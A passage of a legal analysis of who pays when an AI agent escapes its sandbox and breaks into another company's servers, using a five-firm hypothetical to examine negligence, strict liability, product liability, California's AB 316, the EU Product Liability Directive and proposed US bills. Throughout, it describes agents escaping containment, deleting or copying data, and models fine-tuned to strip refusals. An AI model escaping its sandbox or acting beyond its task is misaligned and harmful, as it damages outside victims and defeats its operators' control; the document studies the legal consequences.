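A might also argue that B's changes broke the link between A's conduct and the loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse breaks that link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Thousands of modified open-weight models already circulate, so the removal of refusals is easy to foresee. But some courts have protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer.

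### Proving causation

F must also show that the defendant's carelessness probably caused the intrusion. This may be simple against C, because if the agent left through a connection that C should have blocked, blocking it would have prevented the loss. Against B, F has to separate the effect of fine-tuning from any tendency A's model already had.

An investigator with both models and C's harness could estimate the difference. Suppose that A's original model escapes in 10 of 1,000 repeated runs and B's version in 30. If fine-tuning only added escapes, the share of them that it explains is

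(30 − 10) ÷ 30 ≈ 67%.

It is then more likely than not that F would have escaped harm without B's changes. If B's version had escaped in only 15 runs, the share would be 33%, and F could not prove causation from the statistics alone, even though B had made an escape 50% more likely. The share passes 50% only if fine-tuning more than doubles the risk. The Ninth Circuit applied this threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. Other evidence can make up for a weak ratio. For example, a log showing that the agent took a step that A's model reliably refuses to take would help F a great deal.

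The evidence is harder to gather if C's agent passed part of its task to another company's agent. Srinivasan points out in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that agents usually exchange work without leaving a usable record. Without one, a claimant has little chance of showing which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

### The limit on purely financial loss

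Even if F proves that C was careless and that this caused the intrusion, F may still lose, because American negligence law usually does not compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. The general duty of care protects people and property, and duties covering other kinds of injury are more limited. Judges want to limit liability for financial loss because one accident can cost a great many people money.

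In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income during a months-long leak from a gas storage facility. The leak had driven thousands of residents from the area, but the businesses did not claim it had damaged their property.

The limit does not apply to financial losses that follow from damage to the claimant's own property, so F's case may depend on what the agent did inside its servers. Suppose F spent $1 million replacing machines the agent had made unusable, $2 million restoring deleted data and $2 million on investigators, and lost $5 million in sales while its service was down. If a court accepts that the agent damaged the machines, F can claim their cost and probably the sales it lost as a result. If the agent instead only copied files, and F shut down its service as a precaution, a court may treat the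 whole loss as purely financial.

Deleted data falls somewhere in between. Courts have disagreed about similar questions in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona found physical damage when a power failure wiped programming from a company's computers. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property.

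Some states allow more claims for financial loss. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue their employer for such losses after thieves stole personal data that it had allegedly stored carelessly. But that employer had collected the data from the employees, whereas C had no dealings with F. F could argue that allowing its claim would not lead to unlimited liability, because a break-in harms one identifiable company, unlike a gas leak that affects a whole district. That argument is reasonable, but F could not count on a court accepting it. The federal hacking statute covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, but F would have to prove intent.

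### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

A person who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger may have to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses both examples to argue that frontier AI developers should be liable in the same way.

Porcaro starts from AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at exploiting software flaws and that no safeguard is perfect. Some risk to digital infrastructure therefore remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, which is the usual reason for treating an activity as ultrahazardous. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from interpreting the latest research to decide what a responsible design looks like, and it would stop AI companies from leaving others to pay for harm the companies cause.

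Porcaro suggests that the rule might make a hosting provider and a model's user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. In the five-firm case, F could then demand the whole $10 million from either C or D, and they would have to divide the loss between themselves. D would be paying for a risk it could not see, but it could raise its prices or require customers to prove that their sandboxes are closed. This version of the rule would not cover A or B, since neither hosted nor used the model that broke into F.

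The doctrine fits F's loss badly because, as Porcaro concedes, courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of financial loss and data theft. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers endangers people, and that state legislatures could extend it directly. A hospital whose equipment failed during an intrusion would have a much better chance of succeeding than F.

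The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common use, because it takes enormous computing power, and that the main dispute would therefore be about the risk. That argument helps F less against C, since many businesses now run agents on models they have downloaded. F would do better to describe C's activity more narrowly, for example as running a hacking agent with its safeguards off, if that is what C did.

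Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Many courts still apply an older version of the test that counts usefulness as a factor, but the *Restatement (Third)* leaves it out, so his objection may carry more weight in some states than in others. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are generally reluctant to expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also typically don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it or otherwise given up control of it, which would protect A and B.

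Supporters and critics also disagree about whether reasonable care can remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway car, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was adequate. Defendants could make a similar argument about several of the 2026 incidents, in which somebody had left a connection open. A claimant could answer that OpenAI's agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. But OpenAI could have cut the connection altogether, so that example is not conclusive.

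In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is still an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. For now, strict liability is not an easy alternative for F. Weil himself concludes that current law falls short (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

### Products, services and sound parts

Bystanders such as F can bring product liability claims, but F would first have to show that a firm supplied a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the few existing rulings mostly appeared to exclude software unless it was part of a physical object.

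Courts have since become more open to such claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about an AI chatbot to proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The answer may differ from layer to layer:

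- A and B each supplied a model as a file, identical for everyone who downloads it, which resembles a mass-produced article. They could argue that a file of numbers is closer to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom guide and eaten poisonous ones.
- C's harness is ordinary software, but if C wrote it only for its own use, C did not supply it to anyone.
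- D rents out computing, which is a service.
- E's hardware is plainly a product, but nothing suggests that it was defective.

Even if A's model is a product, it may not be defective. Under the component-parts rule, the supplier of a sound part is not liable just because another firm built it into something dangerous. For example, the maker of a standard electric motor is not normally liable when another company uses the motor in a saw and sells the saw without a guard. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration created the defect.

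A would argue that its model is a general-purpose part and that C made it dangerous by adding tools, retries and an open network. That defence would be weaker if A's engineers had helped C set up the agent. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim against Google as a component maker continue because the teenager's mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. B is in a weaker position than A if it removed the model's refusals, because F could argue that the part was defective before C received it.

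The rule normally leaves the victim with a claim against whoever assembled the finished product. In the five-firm case, however, C assembled the agent for its own use and sold nothing. If A's part was sound, F could therefore have no product liability claim against either firm, because C supplied no product.

The five-firm case has an identifiable assembler, but Srinivasan points out that some agents choose other companies' agents while they are working, so no person selects the combination. A court would then have to decide whether the firm behind the coordinating agent had "assembled" parts it never chose.

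### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The legislature acted as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for state senators, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. It did cite an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

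Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) analysis describes later amendments on defences and evidence as a clarification. The final text lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

In the five-firm case, A developed the AI, B modified it and C used it, so none of them may blame the agent alone, though each may still blame the other two. D and E probably fall outside the rule because they only supplied machines. Srinivasan observes that AB 316 does not settle which company is responsible when several companies' systems interact. F still has to prove every element of its claim against each firm it sues.

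It may also be hard to tell a forbidden defence from a permitted one. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's work to pursue private ends. An employer is usually not liable for harm the employee causes on a frolic. If C made that comparison in California, F could object that this was the forbidden defence that the agent acted autonomously. C could then rephrase the defence as a claim that no reasonable firm would have foreseen what the agent did, which AB 316 allows.

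A lawsuit against OpenAI may provide an early test. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued the company on 29 September. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) identifies the group as Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It says the group alleges a breach of California's hacking law and relies on AB 316 to block the argument that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The complaint describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer, so the court could interpret AB 316 without deciding who is liable when those are different firms.

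### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* settles several questions that American courts have left open. It classes software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the systems involved in the July breach.

F cannot claim under the directive in its own right, because the directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for work. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability. F could use the directive only if it took over an individual victim's rights, for example after compensating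 a customer.

Suppose G, one of F's customers, stored family photographs on F's servers. If the agent destroyed the only copy, G could claim the cost of recovering them. Even a small claim would be possible, because the new rules drop the €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If the agent only copied the photographs, G would have no claim under the directive, which does not treat a data leak as destruction. The directive also does not cover money that an agent loses for its user. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

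**Component makers.** G could sue C, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. American law has a gap here that might protect C. C would also be liable for defects in components it had built into the agent, and G could sue the makers of those components as well. A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The American rule on sound parts is similar, but the directive puts the burden of proof on the component maker.

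D might count as a component maker too. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer has integrated it. C's agent could not run without a machine, though D could argue that general-purpose computing is not part of the agent. If D supplied isolation software, G could also rely on the provision that requires a court to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

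**Open source.** The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, and G could argue that A's was if A released its model to attract customers to a paid service. It is also uncertain whether an open-weight model counts as open-source software when its licence restricts how people may use it. If the exclusion covers A's model, G can still sue C for a defect in it, because C integrated the model into its own product.

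A firm that **substantially modifies** a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own test, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter the hazard or increase the risk. Removing a model's refusals could easily increase the risk, even if B used little computing to do it.

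B could reply that A had foreseen this kind of fine-tuning in its risk assessment, in which case the change would not be substantial under this test. G might also argue that A's licence authorised the change, so the modification stayed within A's control and A remained liable for it. Under the preamble, leaving a modification technically possible is not consent. A licence that expressly permits modification is stronger evidence of consent, but courts will have to decide whether it is enough. If B counts as a manufacturer, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the model its changes did not affect.

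**Evidence and presumptions.** Once G has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult for G to prove, but G can show that they are likely. G would not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

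These rules would only partly make up for C's missing logs. The duty to disclose covers only evidence a defendant has, and C could say it had deleted its logs before anyone asked for them. If the law required the product to keep logs and the product could not, G would have another ground for presuming a defect. The law may not require this for ordinary software work, so G might have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

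**National law.** Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not normally bind private companies directly, so an Austrian G might have to sue under the old law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed.

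F can still sue under the ordinary national law of fault, which the directive leaves in place, but its chances would vary by country. French law has no general bar on compensating purely financial loss, whereas the main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that European lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back liability rules for AI.

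### The hardest element for each theory and firm

The three American columns below cover F's claim. F would also have to overcome the limit on purely financial loss in all three, so the table lists that limit only where it is the main obstacle. The European column covers G's claim, because F cannot bring one there.

| Firm | Negligence | Abnormally dangerous activity | US product liability | EU directive (G's claim) |
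|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Breach: what A should have done differently before releasing the weights | Control: A had already given the model away | Defect: A may have supplied a sound general-purpose part | Scope: whether A's free release was commercial |
| B, modifier | Causation: whether fine-tuning more than doubled the risk | Control: C ran the model, not B | Causation: whether B's changes or C's assembly led to the escape | Modification: whether B's change was substantial |
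| C, deployer | Loss: whether the agent damaged F's property | Type of risk: whether the activity threatens physical harm | Supply: C built the agent for its own use | Defect: what level of safety the public may expect from an agent |
| D, cloud company | Breach: whether D should have noticed the agent or isolated it better | Activity: whether renting out a machine amounts to running the agent | Product: D supplied a service | Component: whether D's service was part of C's agent |
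| E, hardware owner | Breach: nothing suggests that E was careless | Activity: E only owned the machines | Defect: the hardware probably worked as intended | Defect: the hardware probably worked as intended |

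## Dividing the loss among several firms

Suppose F overcomes every obstacle to its claim and a jury finds all five firms at fault: A 40%, B 25%, C 20%, D 10% and E 5%. E's share assumes some carelessness, such as outdated firmware, that the facts so far do not suggest. B is bankrupt and can pay nothing. The rule for dividing a loss determines how much of its $10 million F recovers, and from whom.

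### Four rules and one loss

Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one firm. That firm can then claim *contribution*, recovering from the others what it paid above its own share. Under *several liability*, each firm pays only its own share, though some states spread an insolvent firm's share over the rest. *Channelling* puts all the liability on one named firm and frees the others.

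| Who bears the loss ($ million) | Joint and several, F sues only A | Several | B's share spread over the rest | Channelling to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.50 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 10.00 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, A pays F $10 million and then recovers $3.5 million from C, D and E. If those three cannot pay either, A bears the whole loss. Under several liability, F bears the risk of insolvency and recovers only $7.5 million. To spread B's share among the solvent firms, a court divides each firm's share by their combined 75%, so A pays 40 ÷ 75 × $10 million ≈ $5.33 million.

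American states combine these rules in different ways. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as F's. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court also spread an insolvent party's share over the others in proportion to their fault. F could therefore collect $10 million from A, and A could reduce its share of the loss to $5.33 million. The court rejected an equal split of the insolvent party's share, which in the five-firm case would raise E's bill from $500,000 to $1.125 million.

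Many other states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. A's 40% is below those thresholds, so F would be back to $7.5 million. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive makes all liable firms jointly and severally liable to a consumer such as G.

### How jurors assign the shares

Jurors may find it hard to assign percentages of fault when a machine did the damage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents, including one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault, and divided the fault again.

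About 36% of the participants had blamed the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign its share, they gave some of it to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of that shift was arithmetic, since every remaining share grows when one party is removed. But in 26 answers the victim or the user gained more than this would explain.

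If a jury moved ten percentage points of blame from C to F, F would recover $1 million less. In the few states that bar any claimant who was even slightly at fault, F would recover nothing. Under several liability, F would also lose money whenever jurors moved blame from A to the bankrupt B.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under such a rule, jurors might invent a little fault in a rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. The experiment found little sign of this. After participants learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, they moved a party across it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group that had not heard of it.

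The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim. The researchers also left the developer out of the experiment, reasoning that developers and deployers can agree on their shares by contract or in settlement talks. That is less plausible for A and C, which have never dealt with each other.

### Why a shared loss can weaken care

The rule for dividing a loss also affects how much each firm will spend to prevent it. Suppose C and D each bear half of any loss to outsiders, however careful they were. The chance of an intrusion that costs outsiders $10 million is 6% in a given year, so the expected loss is $600,000. D could spend $150,000 to filter outgoing traffic, which would cut the chance to 4% and the expected loss to $400,000.

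The filter costs $150,000 and saves $200,000, so it is worth having. But D gets only half of the saving, $100,000, so it will not buy the filter. A firm with a fixed share of the loss would need a share above 75% to gain from buying it, and none of the five firms has that much.

Because C and D have a contract, they could agree to pay $75,000 each for the filter, and each would gain $25,000. A has no contract with C, so it would have to find every firm that might run its model and persuade them all to help pay for safer training.

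**Negligence** can restore the incentive, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a court would regard the filter as reasonable care. If D buys it, D spends $150,000 and pays no damages. If D doesn't buy it and C was also careless, D's half of the expected loss is $300,000. If C was careful, D bears the full expected loss of $600,000. Buying the filter is cheaper for D in both cases. F then bears the remaining risk, because it has no claim for intrusions that happen despite everyone's care.

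Negligence does not always have this effect, however:

- Courts may be unable to see who was careless. If missing logs give D a better than even chance of avoiding a judgment, its $300,000 exposure shrinks to less than the cost of the filter.
- Strict proof of causation can also weaken the incentive. If D pays only for intrusions that the filter would have stopped, it faces $200,000 when it alone was careless but only $100,000 when it splits that sum with C. D will then skip the filter if it expects C to be careless.
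- A firm cannot lose more than it has. With assets of $1 million, D would face an expected cost of at most 6% × $1 million = $60,000.
- Courts usually ask whether a firm ran its agents carefully, and seldom whether it should have run fewer of them. A careful C that runs ten times as many agents creates more risk without owing more.

Strict liability would deal with the last problem by making C pay for the harm from every extra run. It would not deal with insolvency. If the firms shared the loss in fixed proportions, D would again refuse to buy the filter.

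Channelling liability to one firm gives that firm the full incentive to prevent harm and leaves the others with none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies the standard economic analysis of accidents to this problem. Under that analysis, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, but if several parties can reduce it, exempting one of them encourages that party to spend too little on prevention.

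*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) favours placing more liability on developers, because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers come to know more than operators. That may prove right in the long run, but the environment allowed nearly all the escapes in Bouke's audit, so the firms responsible for sandboxes can probably still prevent a great deal of harm. The nuclear precedent does not clearly support placing more liability on developers either, since the international nuclear conventions channel liability to the company that operates a plant, not the one that designed the reactor.

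Market pressure may give firms some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates its fees. Its training benefits every customer, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may spend too little. The customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because accidents raise their costs and weaken them against their rivals. The results are similar if the provider is liable for accidents, because it can recover the cost through higher fees.

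Tsoy writes about everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophes. A gives its model away, so it has no fee to raise. F is not a customer of any of the firms, so its loss may not reduce A's or C's sales. For accidents that hurt outsiders, such as pollution, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats liability as critical to making firms bear costs that would otherwise fall on society.

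### What the proposals would change

Several American proposals would create new rules for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released two of them in July 2026 as model bills for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the most capable models as products and make firms along the chain jointly and severally liable for defective ones. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability on developers alone, and only for catastrophes.

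Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Two more sponsors joined in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Vermont's *H.792* (2026) would set similar standards. Before either bill, Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to establish joint and several liability for harm involving AI. Arnold, head of strategy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, addressed a Senate forum in November 2023.

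| Proposal | Who could owe F | Who bears B's unpaid $2.5 million | Main difficulty for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A, B and C, jointly | A or C | Proving a defect, and existing limits on financial loss |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | Other frontier developers | The loss is far below the threshold |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | C, standing in for B | A company may have no right to sue |
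| Vermont H.792 | Developers and larger deployers | Probably F or A | Proving carelessness; C may be exempt |
| LawAI's recommendations | Any responsible firm | The solvent firms | They are principles, not a draft statute |
| Superfund model | Every contributor | Other contributors, or a public fund | Courts would need to decide who counts as a contributor |
| Liability of whoever runs the model | C alone | Nobody, because B owes nothing | C may be unable to pay |

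The Institute's product bill covers developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a *proximate cause* of the harm (one close enough to justify liability). A firm that fine-tunes a model for resale counts as a distributor, so B could be liable even if it is too small to count as a developer. D probably falls outside the bill because it rented out a machine and did not offer the model to anyone, although the definition of a distributor mentions hosting. If A paid the whole $10 million, it would need ordinary state law to recover anything from D or E.

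The bill's main clause is also ambiguous. It makes each firm jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct caused the harm. F would read this to mean that any firm that caused part of the harm owes all of the damages. A would read it as limiting how much each firm owes, which would turn the rule into several liability. The Institute clearly intends F's reading, since the bill also provides for contribution, but a legislature could remove the ambiguity by changing a few words.

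The ARCH Act comes closer to channelling. It exempts deployers, infrastructure companies, component suppliers and users if they are not affiliated with the developer. They can still be liable under other laws, so C could face a negligence claim. The Act applies to at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. F's loss is 1% of the property threshold. If F ran a power grid, the infrastructure clause might cover the same intrusion whatever it cost.

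The two bills also define a developer differently. Under the ARCH Act, a firm is a developer only if it both used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training and developed or controlled a sufficiently dangerous model. Under the product bill, either condition is enough. If A used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it could face claims under the product bill but none under the ARCH Act, even after a catastrophe.

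The Future of Life Institute argues in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), its summary of the product bill, that the firms best placed to prevent harm face the least accountability. That description fits A poorly, because A gave up control of its model by releasing it.

**Who covers an insolvent firm.** Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be held liable in its place. B's fine-tuning would probably make it a developer, so C might owe B's 25% as well as its own 20%, or $4.5 million. C could claim the extra $2.5 million back from B, but B has no money. The rule helps victims when a developer is abroad or anonymous. It also gives C a reason to check its suppliers' finances, but the extra liability could ruin a small deployer.

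If the developer is solvent and before the court, the judge must dismiss the deployer unless it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, confirms that a deployer is liable in its own right only on these two grounds, which do not include careless supervision. F would have to argue that C was also a developer because it designed and coded the agent's harness.

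The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the greatest weakness in F's negligence claim. But it lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, and its definitions treat individuals and corporations as different kinds of person. F might therefore be unable to sue under the bill, even for a harm it recognises.

H.792 is more favorable to deployers. If C proves that a developer's violation caused part of the harm, the court must reduce C's damages by that percentage. C would then owe no more than $2 million, and F would have to recover B's share from someone other than C. The bill also does not count a business as a deployer if it has fewer than 20 employees *or* fewer than 10,000 users of its product. A large company that runs an agent only for itself might have no outside users, so the exemption could cover it too. As under the federal bill, F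 could reply that C was also a developer.

Small firms complicate every rule of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could slow innovation by smaller developers and deployers, but expect the stronger incentive for safety to outweigh this. Exempting a small firm leaves its share of the loss with the victim or with larger firms. The EU directive offers narrower relief. A small software maker stays liable to the victim, but the manufacturer that builds its software into a product can agree in advance not to seek recovery from the software maker.

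**Who must prove the division.** Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. Each contributor to a site is liable and must prove that it should pay less. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that two railway companies owed only 9% of the clean-up costs, based on how much of the land they had owned, for how long, and which chemicals had leaked there.

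An AI system has no obvious equivalent of land area by which to divide the loss. If A's model was likely to attempt an escape and D's isolation was weak, the intrusion could not have happened without both. Blycha and colleagues propose a register showing which firm controls each layer, so that the firm can be held liable when its layer fails. This would work when a single setting was faulty, but not when the failure arose from a combination like that of A's model and D's isolation. Under Superfund's approach, a firm that could not justify a smaller share would owe the whole loss, which would benefit F.

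Superfund can also make the current owner of a site pay for waste that somebody else left there. If courts treated hardware like land, E could owe $10 million without having done anything wrong. A legislature could copy Superfund's burden of proof without copying its list of liable parties.

Hilbert also points to common funds. An excise tax on each vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators contribute to a shared insurance pool. A levy on AI companies could pay F the $2.5 million that B owes. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such schemes as a "net" that compensates victims quickly without assigning fault. But a flat levy would do little to encourage care, because a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one.

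The simplest proposal holds the operator alone liable, by treating whatever an agent does as the act of the firm running it. F would not need to trace the fault through five layers, and C could not avoid liability by choosing an open-weight model. C would also have less reason to avoid learning about its agent's dangers, because knowing about them would no longer make it more likely to lose in court. But C could run the agent through a subsidiary with few assets, and A, B and D would have little reason to improve their own layers. The proposal would need compulsory insurance, or a rule that lets F recover from C's parent company.

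### Whether B's fine-tuning frees A

Suppose B removed the model's refusals, and A says that the result is no longer its product. Under the Institute's product bill, A would have to prove that B made a *substantial alteration* and that this alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. A substantial alteration is one that materially changes the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that A could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model.

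A would probably fail on foreseeability, because fine-tuning that removes refusals is already cheap and common. The bill also excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would enable. There are probably few changes that publishing the weights does not foreseeably enable.

Causation might be easier to prove. Repeated test runs would support A if they showed that B's fine-tuning had more than doubled the rate of escapes. If B's records had disappeared in the bankruptcy, A might be unable to prove either element. In an ordinary negligence claim, the same missing evidence would hurt F.

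Who bears this burden could decide whether F is paid. If A succeeded, B, which is bankrupt, would become the manufacturer for the harm the alteration caused. F would then depend on C and on any claims against D and E under ordinary law. If A failed, it would remain liable to F but could still ask for a smaller share than B's in any division of the loss between them.

The AI LEAD Act uses a different test. It defines "substantial modification" as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. Such a change protects the developer only from strict liability, and only if it was the *sole* cause of the harm. C's harness helped to cause F's loss, so A could not meet that condition. A licence that allows anyone to modify the model would also count against A. The bill does not specify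 who carries the burden of proof, but courts usually place it on a defendant that relies on an exception.

H.792 does not define "material and substantial change" and places the main burden on the claimant. F would have to prove that A knew or should have known of the danger when the model left A's control, and that a safer design was feasible. If A met requirements for testing, documentation and disclosure, it could also gain a presumption that its product was not defective. F could rebut the presumption with evidence, but would start from a weaker position than under the Institute's bill.

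Developers of open-weight models have good reason to object to the Institute's test. Suppose a free release would bring A $2 million in reputation and later business, bring everyone else $50 million in benefits, and cause $5 million in harm. Society would gain $47 million, but if A had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $3 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model private. Liability for the full harm can therefore deter releases that would benefit society overall when most of the benefit goes to other people. The objection is weaker if the expected harm is catastrophic, because the benefits may not outweigh it.

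The product bill would also apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. A could not recall weights that it had published years earlier. The ARCH Act has a separate clause on open weights, which covers foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. But the Act's general clause has no time limit, and a claimant could argue that it still applies after that. The open-weight clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never properly defines. A legislature would need to correct both points before a developer could know how long it would be exposed to liability.

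Arnold acknowledges the burden on open-source development and suggests protecting developers that meet set conditions, or limiting strict liability to the largest developers. Arnold also warns against penalising developers for stolen weights but not for published ones, since a developer could then avoid the penalty by publishing its weights before anyone stole them.

### Contracts among the firms

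The firms may have agreed to divide the loss differently from how a court would. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another firm's losses. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, from April 2025, requires anyone who uses or distributes them to indemnify Meta against related claims by outsiders. If A's licence had such a term and bound C, A could pay F $10 million and then demand the whole sum from C, even though C was only 20% at fault. C could object that the term did not clearly cover A's own negligence, and courts often require explicit wording for that.

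Many suppliers also cap what they owe their customers. OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and Amazon's cloud business uses a similar formula. Suppose D has such a cap and C pays D $60,000 a year. If C pays F the full $10 million and then seeks D's $1 million share from D, D could argue that it owes only $60,000. Unless a court refused to apply the cap, C would bear the other $940,000.

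The cap does not bind F, which never agreed to it. F could still collect D's full $1 million share from D, or the whole $10 million in a state with joint and several liability. D might then recover the money from C under an indemnity. These contracts can change which firm finally bears the loss but do not reduce what F can claim, although F could collect less if they leave C unable to pay.

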